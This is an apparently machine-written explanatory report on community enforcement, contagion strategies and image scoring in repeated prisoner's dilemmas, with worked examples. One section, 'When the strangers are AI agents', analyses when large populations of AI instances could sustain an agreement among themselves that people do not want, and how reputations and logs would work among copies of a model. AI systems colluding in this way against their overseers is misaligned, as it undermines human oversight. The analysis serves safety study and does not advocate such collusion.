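# Community enforcement and indirect reciprocity in large populations of AI agents

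## Why strangers need someone else to punish a cheat

Community enforcement is the punishment of a cheat by people other than the victim. It can sustain cooperation among strangers who will probably never deal with each other twice, where the victim alone has little chance to retaliate. Indirect reciprocity is the form based on reputation, in which people help someone, or refuse to, because of how that person treated third parties. Direct reciprocity is the more familiar tit for tat between two parties who keep meeting. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* distinguishes direct reciprocity, which relies on each individual's own memories of a partner, from indirect reciprocity, which relies on the collective memory of a group.

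Online markets are the standard modern example. A buyer on eBay who receives a shoddy product will rarely trade with that seller again, and the dispute is too small for a court. But the buyer can leave a bad rating, which the seller's future customers read. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the game theory, adds an example from rural western Kenya. Miguel and Gugerty (2005) found that ethnically mixed areas there had worse-funded primary schools and worse-kept wells, and that their school committees put less pressure on parents who had not paid. They suggested that people can sanction each other within a group, where everyone knows everyone, but not across groups. Wolitzky points out that their formal model assumed this. Deriving it would require a model of who meets whom and who finds out what.

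*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) presents an early model in which agents change partners over time and follow a norm under which others sanction an agent who defects against one partner. Most later work uses the same elements.

### The two games

In the donation game, one player, the donor, can choose to give up a payoff of c so that another player, the recipient, gains a larger payoff of b. The running example from here on is a population of a million agents with b = 3 and c = 1.

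Now let both players in a pair give or not give at the same time. Each player's payoff is then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| **Defect** | b = 3 | 0 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. A player saves c by defecting, whatever the partner does. Two selfish players who face no future consequences will therefore both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

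Economists usually scale the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 1 + g, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets −l. Dividing every payoff by b − c puts the donation game in this form. The defector's b becomes b/(b − c), which equals 1 + c/(b − c), so g = c/(b − c). The exploited cooperator's −c becomes −c/(b − c), so l is also c/(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, both g and l are 0.5.

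The quantities g and l need separate letters because they differ in prisoner's dilemmas other than the donation game. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, give the example of animals mobbing a predator, where l is larger than g because joining in is always risky but much less so when others join too. They regard the donation game, where g and l are exactly equal, as a knife-edge case that hides a distinction their results depend on.

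### Meeting, lasting and refusing

Under random matching, each player meets a partner drawn uniformly from the other N − 1 players each round. The continuation probability δ is the chance that a player is still there next round. A player can then expect δ/(1 − δ) further rounds, which is nine if δ is 0.9 and ninety-nine if it is 0.99. The algebra is the same if δ instead measures patience, the weight a player gives to next round's payoff. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) treats δ as the probability of staying, with players dropping out at random and newcomers replacing them.

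The only way to punish a cheat in these games is to refuse to cooperate with it. A player who always defects can never earn less than 0, so even a whole community can take away at most the b − c that the cheat would otherwise have earned each round, which is 2 in the example. Refusing also saves the punisher c in that round, although an onlooker may mistake the refusal for cheating.

So the size of a single punishment is the same whoever delivers it. What varies, and varies enormously, is how often it arrives.

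### If only the victim punishes

Under personal enforcement, each agent keeps a private list of the partners who have defected on it. It never cooperates with them again, but it cooperates with everyone else.

An agent that cheats one partner saves c now. In any later round it meets that same partner with chance 1/(N − 1), and each such meeting costs it b − c. Everybody else goes on cooperating with it, because they know nothing about the matter. Its expected loss over all the rounds it has left is therefore

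δ/(1 − δ) × (b − c)/(N − 1),

and it has no reason to cheat only if this loss is at least c. That gives the condition

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (N − 1) × c/(b − c).

For a million agents with b = 3 and c = 1, the right-hand side is 499,999.5. A grudge held by one victim therefore deters an agent from cheating only if the agent expects at least about 500,000 further rounds, which means δ of about 0.999998. Over that many rounds, the agent would meet its victim 0.5 times on average. It loses 2 at each meeting, so its expected loss is 1, which equals its gain from cheating.

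In Wolitzky's general version, pairwise grudges work when (1 − δ)N is small, meaning that each pair meets often within a lifetime. Frequent trading alone isn't enough, because in a large population an agent can trade every round for years and almost never meet the same partner twice.

Direct reciprocity also requires a lot of memory. Over 500,000 rounds, an agent in the example would deal with roughly 390,000 different partners and would have to recognise every past cheat among them. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* treats direct reciprocity as problematic even in well-connected, medium-sized populations, partly because memory is limited. Software can easily store the list of cheats, but an agent would still have to wait a long time to meet any one of them again.

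### If everyone sees and everyone punishes

Now go to the opposite extreme. Every agent sees every action in every pair, and after a defection everyone refuses the cheat for good. The cheat still saves c once, but it now loses b − c in every later round and not just in one round out of 999,999. The condition becomes

c ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (b − c),

which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b. In the example that is one third, or an expected half of one further round.

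The population size, N, has dropped out. Wolitzky also observes that, in repeated games generally, the patience cooperation requires does not depend on the size of the population when everyone observes everything. Under full observation, a million agents need no more patience to cooperate than two agents who only ever meet each other.

| Population | Further rounds needed, only the victim punishes | Further rounds needed, everyone sees and punishes |
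|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | about 5,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500,000 | 0.5 |

(These figures are for the version in which both players in a pair can give. Work on reputation often lets only one of them give, with the roles drawn at random. An agent then earns half as much per round on average, has half as much to lose, and needs twice as many further rounds. Under full observation the threshold for δ rises from one third to one half.)

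Passing the threshold does not guarantee cooperation. If everyone expects everyone else to defect, defecting is the best reply at any δ, so the population can stay stuck in defection. Bowles and Gintis call the problem of getting everyone to coordinate on cooperation the "missing choreographer". This problem may well be harder in larger groups, but in 2022 Wolitzky knew of no work that had settled the question for repeated games. The calculation also assumes that nobody errs and that every agent responds to incentives.

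The larger objection is to assuming full observation at all, because each agent would have to observe all million actions in each round of the example. Under personal enforcement, an agent observes only its partner's action.

### How much does anyone need to know?

Spot checks are the simplest thing between the two extremes. Let some public channel announce the actions of K agents, picked at random each round, and let everyone refuse any agent that the channel has exposed. A cheat now gets caught with chance K/N, and the condition becomes

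δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (N/K) × c/(b − c).

For checks to deter cheating, each of the million agents needs about 500 further rounds if there are a thousand checks a round, and 500,000 if there is one. A public channel that exposes one random agent a round therefore deters cheating about as well as private grudges do.

A cleverer announcement of the same length can't do much better than spot checks. Wolitzky reports a theorem he proved with Takuo Sugaya for populations where each player's conduct is somewhat noisy. If the public signal carries K bits a round and (1 − δ)N/K is large, then in every equilibrium the players behave almost as if they had no future. Spot checks come within a factor of about log N of this limit. A single aggregate figure, such as the overall rate of cooperation, is therefore close to useless in a large population, because one agent's conduct barely changes it.

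A population can get around this limit if its stock of information grows with its size while each agent reads only a small part of it. An agent about to deal with a stranger needs only that stranger's history, not the other 999,998. A rating system works this way, with an entry for every member that the next partner looks up. Pei (2024) notes in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* that in populations so large that economists model them as a continuum, cooperation requires players to have some information about their partners' histories.

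In 1992, Kandori found more hopeful results for finite populations. He gave an example in which a community cooperates even though each member knows only its own experience, because one defection would set off a chain reaction of others. He also showed that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that is systematically updated.

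The label should contain more than first-order information, which is only what an agent did. Suppose that agent A refused to help agent B yesterday. The refusal alone is enough to make A look bad. But if B was a known cheat, A was doing what community enforcement requires, and a population that punished A would be punishing it for enforcing the rules. Second-order information also includes B's reputation. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, for instance, models an observer who judges a donor both by whether the donor helped and by what the observer thinks of the recipient.

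Economists and biologists use the term "second-order" differently. In the 2020 paper by Clark and colleagues, a record is second-order if it depends on a player's own actions and on what the partners did in those same encounters. They call a record "interdependent" if it also depends directly on the partner's own record. From here on, this report uses the biologists' meaning, in which second-order information is an action together with the reputation of the partner who received it.

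Full observation supplies all of this, which is why the figure is a simple one third. The rest of the subject is about how close a population can get to that figure when its members know much less.

### When the strangers are AI agents

The algebra doesn't depend on what the players are made of. Here, an AI agent is one running copy of a model (an instance) that has payoffs of some kind at stake and can cooperate or defect. The question matters for AI safety because large numbers of AI systems might keep an agreement among themselves, whether or not people want them to. One argument for expecting this is that copies of a model reason alike, so each expects the others to choose as it does and therefore cooperates. But if ordinary punishment can enforce the agreement, the systems don't need to reason this way, and selfish systems with nothing in common could keep it too.

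Several of the quantities do change, though, with opposing effects. Populations could be very large, which would undermine personal enforcement but do no harm under full observation. Software can also deal quickly. 500,000 rounds take less than six days at one deal a second, but most of a year at one deal a minute. At the faster rate, a population of long-lived agents might conceivably sustain cooperation even if each agent punished only those who had cheated it.

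But many instances are short-lived. An instance might start up for a single task and expect fifty more deals before it ends. The threat of punishment by its victims alone could keep it cooperating only in a population of about a hundred. If every agent could observe every deal, fifty deals would be more than enough to keep it cooperating in a population of any size, provided that it cares about its own payoff in those deals.

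When AI agents share weights, it is harder to say what counts as one player. If ten thousand instances run the same model, the conduct of one is evidence about the rest, and a partner might reasonably hold one instance's defection against all of them. It is also unclear how replacing a disgraced instance with a fresh one affects its reputation, since everything that produced the behaviour is still there.

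Logging is the feature of computer systems that most favours collective punishment. A system could easily record every favour that an agent did or refused, which a village cannot do. Somebody would still have to keep the log, and the agents would need access to it and some reason to believe it. They would also need the context of each entry, or they would refuse to help agents that had punished cheats as well as the cheats themselves.

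## Contagion among anonymous players, 1992 to 2020

The simplest form of community enforcement needs no log. The players in Kandori's 1992 example are anonymous. Each sees what its current partner does, but cannot tell who the partner is and never learns what happened in any other pair. An agent that has been cheated would not recognise the cheat if they met again, so it can respond only by treating everybody worse.

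Under the contagion strategy, every agent starts out cooperating and continues as long as both sides have cooperated in all of its deals. Once either side defects in one of its deals, the agent defects on everyone from then on. Suppose that A cheats B. In the next round A and B both defect, say on C and D, and in the round after that all four defect on whomever they meet. Economists call an agent "infected" once it has switched to defecting. The infection spreads until nobody will cooperate with A.

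*Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) sets out two incentives that the strategy has to provide. An agent that has seen only cooperation must want to keep cooperating, and one that has just met a defection must want to defect against later partners, even though it could slow the collapse by cooperating. If only the first incentive holds, the strategy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it while the others follow it, but agents might not want to carry out the threat. Game theorists therefore ask for a sequential equilibrium, in which every agent would also want to follow the strategy after a defection, given reasonable beliefs about what it hasn't seen.

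### How fast one defection spreads

Let x be the share of agents still uninfected. An uninfected agent stays that way for another round only if its partner is uninfected too, which has a chance of about x. The uninfected share in the next round is therefore about x². Squaring it again every round, starting from one infected agent among N, leaves an uninfected share after t rounds of

(1 − 1/N)^(2^t) ≈ exp(−2^t/N).

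At first the number of infected agents doubles each round, because they rarely meet each other. Camera and Gioffré (2014) point out in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* that it can never grow faster than that. In a population of a million, almost nothing seems to happen for fifteen rounds, and then cooperation disappears within about seven more.

| Rounds since the first defection | Share of a million agents infected |
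|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 3% |
| 18 | 23% |
| 20 | 65% |
| 22 | 98% |
| 24 | practically all |

This speed determines whether cheating pays. A cheat earns b from every cooperator it meets and 0 from every infected agent. As a rough approximation, suppose that it meets only cooperators for T rounds and only infected agents afterwards, with T equal to log₂ N, or about 20 for a million agents. Its total payoff is then b(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ), while an honest agent earns (b − c)/(1 − δ). Cheating does not pay if

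δ^T ≥ c/b.

Under full observation the condition was δ ≥ c/b. The only difference here is that punishment arrives after T rounds instead of one. For a million agents with b = 3 and c = 1, δ must be at least about 0.95.

This formula is a rough estimate for the running example, not a theorem from the literature, but it can be checked against an exact condition. Camera and Gioffré define the contact rate as the share of a defector's future deals, weighted by δ, that it can expect to have with cooperators. An agent gains nothing by cheating if the contact rate after a first defection is at most 1/(1 + g), which is two thirds in the example. Adding up the chances of meeting a cooperator in each round, using the squaring rule, gives a threshold for δ of 0.945 with a million agents, compared with 0.947 from the rough formula.

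The formula is less accurate in small populations. For 20 agents with g = 0.1, Camera and Gioffré report a threshold of 0.48. Adding up the chances round by round also gives 0.48, but the formula gives 0.57. The formula leaves out the cheat's losses before round T, which matter most when δ is low.

The table below uses the round-by-round sums and compares contagion with the two extremes from the previous section.

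| Population | Further rounds needed, only the victim punishes | Contagion | Everyone sees and punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5 | about 5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | about 5,000 | about 11 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500,000 | about 17 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 500 million | about 26 | 0.5 |

Increasing the population from a million agents to a billion adds only nine rounds. So for the first incentive, agents who know only their own experience can, surprisingly, do nearly as well as agents who see everything.

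Camera and Gioffré also let each agent observe the actions of some randomly chosen agents outside its own pair, and prove that this strengthens the incentives to cooperate and to punish. If each of the million agents saw eight others besides its partner, the number infected would grow about tenfold a round, and the infection would spread through the population in about six rounds.

### Why a victim might not retaliate

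Kandori had trouble with the second incentive. In the round after A cheated it, B has every reason to think that it and A are the only infected agents among a million. Its next partner, C, is almost certainly a cooperator. If B defects on C, it saves c, which is 1, but it also infects C, so there will be four infected agents in the following round instead of the three there would be if B cooperated.

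An infection that starts from four agents is about 0.415 rounds (log₂(4/3)) ahead of one that starts from three. A very patient B that holds back once can therefore expect to meet 0.415 more cooperators before cooperation collapses, and it can exploit each of them for 3. The expected gain of about 1.245 exceeds the 1 that B saves by defecting now. So B would rather hold back, as would every later victim that believed itself to be among the first.

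Kandori dealt with this by assuming a large l, the loss from cooperating with a defector. B then has a reason not to cooperate, since its next partner might be A again. But the chance of that is only one in 999,999, so l would have to be about 245,000 to make up the missing 0.245. In the example, l is 1. The required l would also double whenever the population doubled. Camera and Gioffré give a simpler bound, (N − 2) × (b − c), or about two million, which is sufficient for any δ and any belief about how many agents are infected. Pei calls the required l "implausibly large" for big populations.

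But this difficulty arises only when B is very patient. The extra cooperators B preserves by not retaliating don't benefit it until about 18 rounds later, when the infection would otherwise have reached them. A less patient B gives that later benefit less weight and takes the immediate gain from retaliating. In the same calculation for a million agents, B prefers to retaliate as long as δ is below about 0.988.

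Plain contagion therefore works in the running example if δ lies between about 0.945 and 0.988, meaning that an agent expects between 17 and about 80 further rounds. It works among AI instances that expect fifty more deals but not among those that expect five thousand, which have too much to gain from keeping the population cooperative a little longer.

### Ellison's amnesty

In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, Ellison (1994) removed the need for a large l. He found two ways to make very patient agents act as if they were less patient.

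The first is a random amnesty. At the end of every round, all agents see the same random number. With probability q, any punishment under way continues; otherwise, every infected agent goes back to cooperating. Because an amnesty may wipe out the effects of a defection, agents discount those effects by δq instead of δ in both incentives.

Suppose δ is 0.999, which is too high for plain contagion in the example. Setting q to 0.946 lowers δq to 0.945. An amnesty then occurs about once every 18 rounds.

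The amnesty makes a first defection more tempting, because the punishment may end early. It also makes victims more willing to retaliate, because slowing the infection is worth less if an amnesty may stop it anyway. Ellison had to show that, whatever g, l and N are, some value of q deters the first defection and makes victims willing to retaliate.

His argument, as Pei explains it, is that each additional infected agent does less harm than the one before. Suppose that who meets whom in every future round is fixed in advance, and that k agents are infected at the start. Adding one more harms you only when you meet a partner whom the extra agent has infected, directly or through others, and whom the first k would not have reached by then. The larger k is, the fewer such partners there are.

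In a large population, the squaring rule implies that a very patient defector loses log₂((k + 1)/k) future meetings with cooperators when the number of infected agents rises from k to k + 1. The loss is 1 meeting when k is 1, 0.58 when k is 2, and only 0.0014 when k is 1,000. Camera and Gioffré use a different method to derive the same limit of 1 for the step from one infected agent to two.

Now choose q so that an agent in a fully cooperative population is exactly indifferent between cooperating and committing the first defection. Then consider an agent that is already infected:

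- If its partner is uninfected, defecting brings the same immediate gain as a first defection would, but does less damage to the agent's own future.
- If its partner is already infected, defecting avoids the loss l and has no effect on the future at all.

In both cases the agent prefers to defect. According to Pei, this holds for every prisoner's dilemma and every population size if δ is high enough.

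A random number that a million agents all see in every round is a kind of public institution, and the aim was to do without one. Ellison's second device replaces the random number with counting rounds. The agents treat rounds 1, 21, 41 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 22, 42 and so on as another, up to twenty separate games. An agent that meets a defection in one game defects only in later rounds of that same game. Consecutive rounds of a game are twenty rounds apart, so the weight on the next one is δ^20. With δ = 0.999 this is 0.98, which is inside the range where plain contagion works.

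Agents must all count rounds and agree on where the count began. This is easy for software, but harder if agents join at different times and trade at different speeds. Punishment also becomes slower, so an infection that took 20 rounds to spread now takes 400.

### Errors, and who pays for them

So far nobody has defected by mistake. Under plain contagion a single mistaken defection is enough to end cooperation permanently.

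Replacing players doesn't stop the contagion. In Kandori's model, the same agents stay in the game throughout. Suppose instead that a share 1 − δ of agents leaves each round and uninfected newcomers take their places. If x is the uninfected share in one round, the share in the next is δx² + (1 − δ). With δ = 0.95, the uninfected share falls to about 5% and stays there, because newcomers cooperate once or twice, then meet a defection and become infected. Agents are still punishing the original defection long after the cheat and all its contemporaries have left.

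Ellison argued that contagion need not be so fragile. With the amnesty, cooperation recovers after an error, so agents cooperate nearly all the time if each errs independently with a small enough probability and δ is high enough. Without the public random number, errors eventually end cooperation in each of the interleaved games. Payoffs can still be close to those of full cooperation if agents are very patient, because they divide their rounds among so many games that they play only a few rounds of each in the time that matters to them.

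In Pei's statement of the result, the permitted error rate depends on the size of the population, and for a million agents it is tiny. A million agents take 20 million actions in twenty rounds, so an error rate of one in 20 million would produce one error every twenty rounds on average. An infection takes about that long to spread, and the wait for an amnesty is about as long. The error rate would have to be well below one in 20 million for cooperation to be the normal state.

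Now suppose that agents slip once in a thousand actions. A thousand fresh errors then occur every round, and cooperation collapses within about ten rounds of each amnesty. Worse, deliberate cheating becomes almost free. One more defection on top of a thousand others costs the cheat about 0.0014 future meetings with cooperators, worth 0.004, and it gains 1. The diminishing harm that made Ellison's victims willing to retaliate also removes the reason not to cheat, once errors are common. (Agents who defect on principle are a further problem that Ellison recognised, and one that Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, later showed to be fatal.)

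The punishment also falls almost entirely on the innocent. In the amnesty example, where q = 0.946, an infection has about a one in three chance of lasting 20 rounds, by which time it has reached most of the population. If it does, a million agents then lose 2 each per round for another 18 rounds or so on average, a total of around 36 million, in response to a cheat that gained 1. In theory the threat deters everyone and these losses never occur, but in practice somebody will make a mistake and set them off.

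Sugaya and Wolitzky note elsewhere that contagion makes cooperation break down as fast as possible after a defection, and is therefore the harshest possible punishment. They ask why real societies so often rely on gossip and on punishing individuals instead. A harsher threat is better only if nobody has to carry it out, because carrying it out destroys more cooperation.

In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) measure this loss in a model where errors are routine. A deal between two cooperators succeeds with probability p, and a failure looks just like cheating. Unlike Kandori's players, theirs can see a partner's past successes and failures. They study a tolerant version of contagion, in which a failure turns an agent into a permanent defector only with some probability. They prove that when agents expect to stay long enough,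 no other equilibrium gives higher welfare, provided that partners never settle for mutual defection when mutual cooperation would also be an equilibrium between them and better for both.

In the running example, where g is 0.5, their formula implies that the population gets about 88% of the payoff from full cooperation if 5% of honest deals fail. If more than one in nine fail, no cooperation survives. Two agents who deal only with each other lose less from the same noise, because a failure between them can't spread to anyone else. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that community enforcement is comparatively good at supporting low-stakes dealings, where the gain from cheating is small relative to the value of cooperating.

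### When punishing hurts the punisher

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that retaliates at least saves the cost of cooperating. Many exchanges offer no such reward. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, use the example of sellers who choose between high and low effort and buyers who choose between an expensive and a cheap product. Sellers and buyers form two separate communities of equal size, and each round pairs every seller with a random buyer. The seller's payoff comes first:

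| | Expensive product | Cheap product |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Low effort** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Sellers always gain by cutting effort. Buyers want the expensive product if the seller works hard and the cheap one if not.

Deb and González-Díaz prove that contagion fails here whenever there are more than two sellers and two buyers, however patient the players are. A buyer who receives low effort in the first round knows that only one seller has cheated. In a large market the next seller is almost certainly honest, so the buyer would get 2 from the expensive product and only 1 from the cheap one. Retaliating by buying the cheap one would also turn that honest seller into a permanent shirker, which would lower the buyer's later payoffs.

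Their solution is to delay the punishment until the victims have company. Play goes through three phases:

1. For a long first phase, sellers work hard and buyers buy the expensive product. A buyer who meets a shirking seller carries on as if nothing had happened.
2. For a shorter second phase, sellers shirk and buyers buy the expensive product anyway. Buyers who met a shirker in the first phase now switch to the cheap product for good.
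3. After that, everyone cooperates permanently. Anyone who meets a deviation in the second or third phase switches permanently to low effort or the cheap product.

The delay works because of what a cheated buyer believes. She assumes that some seller started shirking in the first round. That seller knows that punishment is coming whatever he does, so he keeps shirking until the phase ends. By then he has met nearly every buyer. The cheated buyer therefore expects nearly all the other buyers to switch when she does and the sellers to follow soon afterwards, so she would preserve almost no cooperation by holding back.

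The second phase handles the unlikely case in which a buyer has met a shirker in every round of the first phase. She would conclude that it was the same seller each time and that she is his only victim, so restraint might seem worthwhile. But the seller doesn't know he has cheated only one buyer, so he will keep shirking into the third phase and start the contagion there, whatever she does. If the second phase is long enough, she does better by buying the cheap product for the short-term gain.

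If Deb and González-Díaz's scheme works at one value of the discount factor δ, it works at every higher value, whereas Ellison's amnesty has to be set for the particular δ that all agents share. Deb and González-Díaz also consider their strategies plausible because each agent strictly prefers to follow them.

This arrangement is hard to agree on in a very large population. The cheating seller has to reach nearly every buyer during the first phase. With 500,000 buyers, he needs about 2.3 million rounds to meet 99% of them, and the first phase must still be short compared with the agents' horizons. Everyone also has to start together, which doesn't happen in a population with constant turnover. An agent who first meets a deviation in round ten million must be certain that the trouble began in round one. That is a strange belief, though Deb and González-Díaz can make it formally consistent by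 treating early deviations as infinitely more likely than late ones.

### Talking through actions

A folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself. Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games With Anonymous Random Matching*, proved one for anonymous players in almost all two-player games with symmetric roles. Their players have no records, messages or public random numbers. The theorem covers lopsided outcomes, such as a norm that lets some agents defect while the rest must cooperate. Contagion can't support these outcomes because it punishes the whole population for one player's deviation.

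The players do this by using their actions as a code. They are numbered and take turns sending. A player sends a 1 by defecting for T rounds and then cooperating for T rounds, and sends a 0 by doing the reverse. Everyone else cooperates meanwhile. A listener who met a defection only in the first half reads a 1, and one who met a defection only in the second half reads a 0. Any other pattern counts as an error.

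An anonymous listener could try to interfere by defecting as well. But anyone who met the real sender during the half in which it defects will read either the correct message or an error, never the opposite message. Deb and colleagues deter such interference by making everyone worse off when an error occurs.

A listener who happened to meet the sender in every round of the first half would know that nobody else had received the message, and might exploit this. To prevent this, the construction occasionally appoints an agent as a jammer, which sometimes defects in every round of a message when it should be listening. A listener who sees an improbable run of defections then concludes that someone is jamming and that everyone else has noticed too.

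If agents can communicate, they can run audits. They play normally for a long stretch, then one agent picks a past round at random and everyone reports what they did and saw in it. Everyone else's reports are enough to work out what any one agent did. For example, agents who defected against a defector always come in pairs, so if the others report an odd number of them, the remaining agent must have done so too. Nobody knows in advance which round will be picked, so the audit deters cheating in every round.

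If an audit exposes a cheat, everyone punishes for the rest of that block of rounds. The players then adjust each agent's future payoff separately, lowering the cheat's and compensating the others only for what they lose by punishing. So in principle a population without any records can single out the guilty, though an innocent agent may still end up worse off than before the offence.

Sending messages this way takes too long in a large population. Each binary digit is sent in two halves, and the sender has to meet every other agent in each half for the message to get through. Among a million agents, each half takes about 14 million rounds on average, so one digit takes about 28 million. At the start of each block, every agent in turn has to send at least one digit. At one round a second, that alone would take nearly 900,000 years.

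Deb and colleagues call the construction a benchmark, not a description of behaviour, and say explicitly that it fixes the population size before asking how patient agents must be. They conclude that, for a fixed number of very patient agents, institutions such as ratings, guilds and credit bureaus achieve nothing that individual memory and counting could not. Such institutions are therefore worth having only if agents are impatient or the alternatives are too complicated, too fragile or too unrealistic. A million agents that each expect fifty more deals could rely on plain contagion if none of them ever made a mistake, so their main reason to keep records is that contagion is fragile.

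## Image scoring, 1998 to 2001

Contagion punishes a whole population because nobody can tell who cheated. If each agent had a public score, the others could withhold cooperation from the cheat alone. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) studied a simple score of this kind in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* and a companion paper, *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. They took the idea of indirect reciprocity from Richard Alexander, who had argued that moral systems are built on it.

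The image-scoring model is a donation game in which only one player in each pair can give. Every player starts with a score of 0. Donors gain a point when they help and lose one when they refuse, whoever the recipient is, and the recipient's score stays the same. A player's strategy is a number k, and the player helps only recipients whose score is at least k. Scores run from −5 to +5, so a player with k = −5 helps everyone and a player with k = +6 helps no one. A player with k = 0 helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. Players whose help depends on the recipient's score are called discriminators.

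### The simulations

The first simulation began with 100 players using random strategies. Each generation consisted of 125 random pairings, so each player took part in 2.5 on average. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherited their parent's strategy but not its score. After 150 generations almost everyone played k = 0, and by generation 166 every other strategy had died out. The same two players hardly ever met twice, so direct reciprocity cannot explain the result.

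Cooperation was less secure once Nowak and Sigmund let one offspring in a thousand switch to a random strategy, and the population went through endless cycles. When everybody has a good score, discriminators have nobody to refuse, so they earn as much as players who help unconditionally. Unconditional helpers can therefore become common through drift, or chance differences in who leaves offspring. Defectors then take over by exploiting these helpers, until discriminators drive the defectors out again. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations that left out the unconditional helpers.

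The companion paper draws an odd conclusion from these cycles, which is that frequent attacks by defectors can protect cooperation. Consider a version with two rounds, in each of which every player gets one chance to give and one to receive, with b = 3 and c = 1. Suppose a few defectors enter a population of discriminators and unconditional helpers:

- If discriminators make up more than two thirds of the population, the defectors die out at once.
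- If discriminators make up between half and two thirds, the defectors spread at first and then die out, leaving a larger share of discriminators than before.
- If discriminators make up less than half, the defectors take over.

Frequent attacks restore the share of discriminators before it can drift below half.

The results so far assume that everyone knows everyone's score. Nowak and Sigmund also ran a version in which about ten random onlookers saw each deal, and each player kept its own private scores for the others. Strategies that help newcomers made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and only 18% in groups of 100. Each player chose whether to help about ten times in its life. Any other player would see more than half of those choices in a group of 20, but only about one in a group of 100. In a population of a million, agents could learn almost nothing about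 each other this way.

### How often a donor must know the score

To find out how much knowledge is enough, Nowak and Sigmund simplified the score to good or bad, depending only on what a player did the last time it was a donor. A discriminator helps unless it knows that the recipient's score is bad. Let q now stand for the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score. (In the previous section, q was the chance that punishment continued.)

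Suppose that everyone else is a discriminator with a good score. An agent that refuses to help saves c, but has a bad score until its next turn as a donor. Each time it is a recipient before then, the donor knows its score with probability q and refuses, so the agent loses qb on average. Each round makes an agent a donor or a recipient with equal probability. A long-lived agent is therefore a recipient once, on average, before its next turn as a donor. Helping pays if

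qb ≥ c, or equivalently q ≥ c/b.

Nowak and Sigmund compare this with Hamilton's rule, under which evolution favours helping a relative if the degree of relatedness exceeds c/b. Here, acquaintance takes the place of relatedness.

In the running example, donors must know the scores of at least a third of the recipients they meet. They must know more if lives are short, because a cheat may leave before anyone refuses it. The expected number of turns as a recipient before the next turn as a donor is then δ/(2 − δ) instead of 1, and the condition becomes

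δ/(2 − δ) × qb ≥ c.

This means that an agent must expect at least 2c/(bq − c) further rounds, which matches the condition in Nowak and Sigmund's papers. With b = 3 and c = 1:

| Chance that a donor knows the score (q) | Further rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 40% | 10 |
| 35% | 40 |
| One third or less | no number is enough |

An AI instance that expects fifty more deals needs q to be about 35%.

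The size of the population doesn't appear in the condition, but it affects q if agents learn by watching each other. With a million agents, roughly a third of them would have to see or hear about each deal. If agents look up scores in a shared log instead, q is the chance that a lookup succeeds, which need not fall as the population grows. These instances would still have a reason to help even if six in ten lookups failed.

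Donors also need a policy for recipients they know nothing about. The companion paper shows that, once discriminators make up more than c/b of the population, those who help strangers outcompete more suspicious ones. Helping a stranger earns a good score, which is worth more than the help costs. Nowak and Sigmund compare this first act of help to a club's entrance fee.

### Why refuse a defector?

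In *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) objected that the condition q ≥ c/b explains why an agent would help someone with a good score, but not why it would refuse someone with a bad one. The whole system depends on such refusals.

Under image scoring, helping a known defector improves a donor's score as much as helping anyone else, and it lowers the donor's payoff by the same amount, c. Let V be the value to the donor of having a good score instead of a bad one.

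- If V is greater than c, the donor should help everybody, defectors included.
- If V is less than c, the donor should help nobody.
- If V equals c, the donor is indifferent. It loses nothing by discriminating, but gains nothing either.

For an agent that expects fifty more deals in a population of discriminators who know every score, V is 3 × 50/52, or about 2.88. If it refuses to help a known defector, it saves 1 but loses 2.88 in future help, a net loss of 1.88. It would do better to help everyone and ignore scores. But if every agent did that, no agent would be refused help, so a good score would bring no benefit and agents could defect freely.

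If a share x of these agents discriminate and the rest help everyone, V is 2.88x, so it equals c, which is 1, only when x is about 35%. In Nowak and Sigmund's equations, defectors take over if the share of discriminators falls below this same level, so an agent loses nothing by discriminating only when cooperation is about to collapse.

Nowak and Sigmund wrote that a discriminator who punishes a low-scoring player by refusing to help lowers its own score, and they simulated players who took their own scores into account. In one simulation, the most common strategy was to help only if the recipient's score was at least 0 and the donor's own score was below 1. Players with this strategy stopped helping once another point was of no use to them. When strategies considered both scores, between 55% and 80% of interactions were cooperative, depending on the set-up. When strategies considered only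 the donor's own score, which is all that a selfish donor has reason to consider, fewer than 0.1% of interactions were cooperative.

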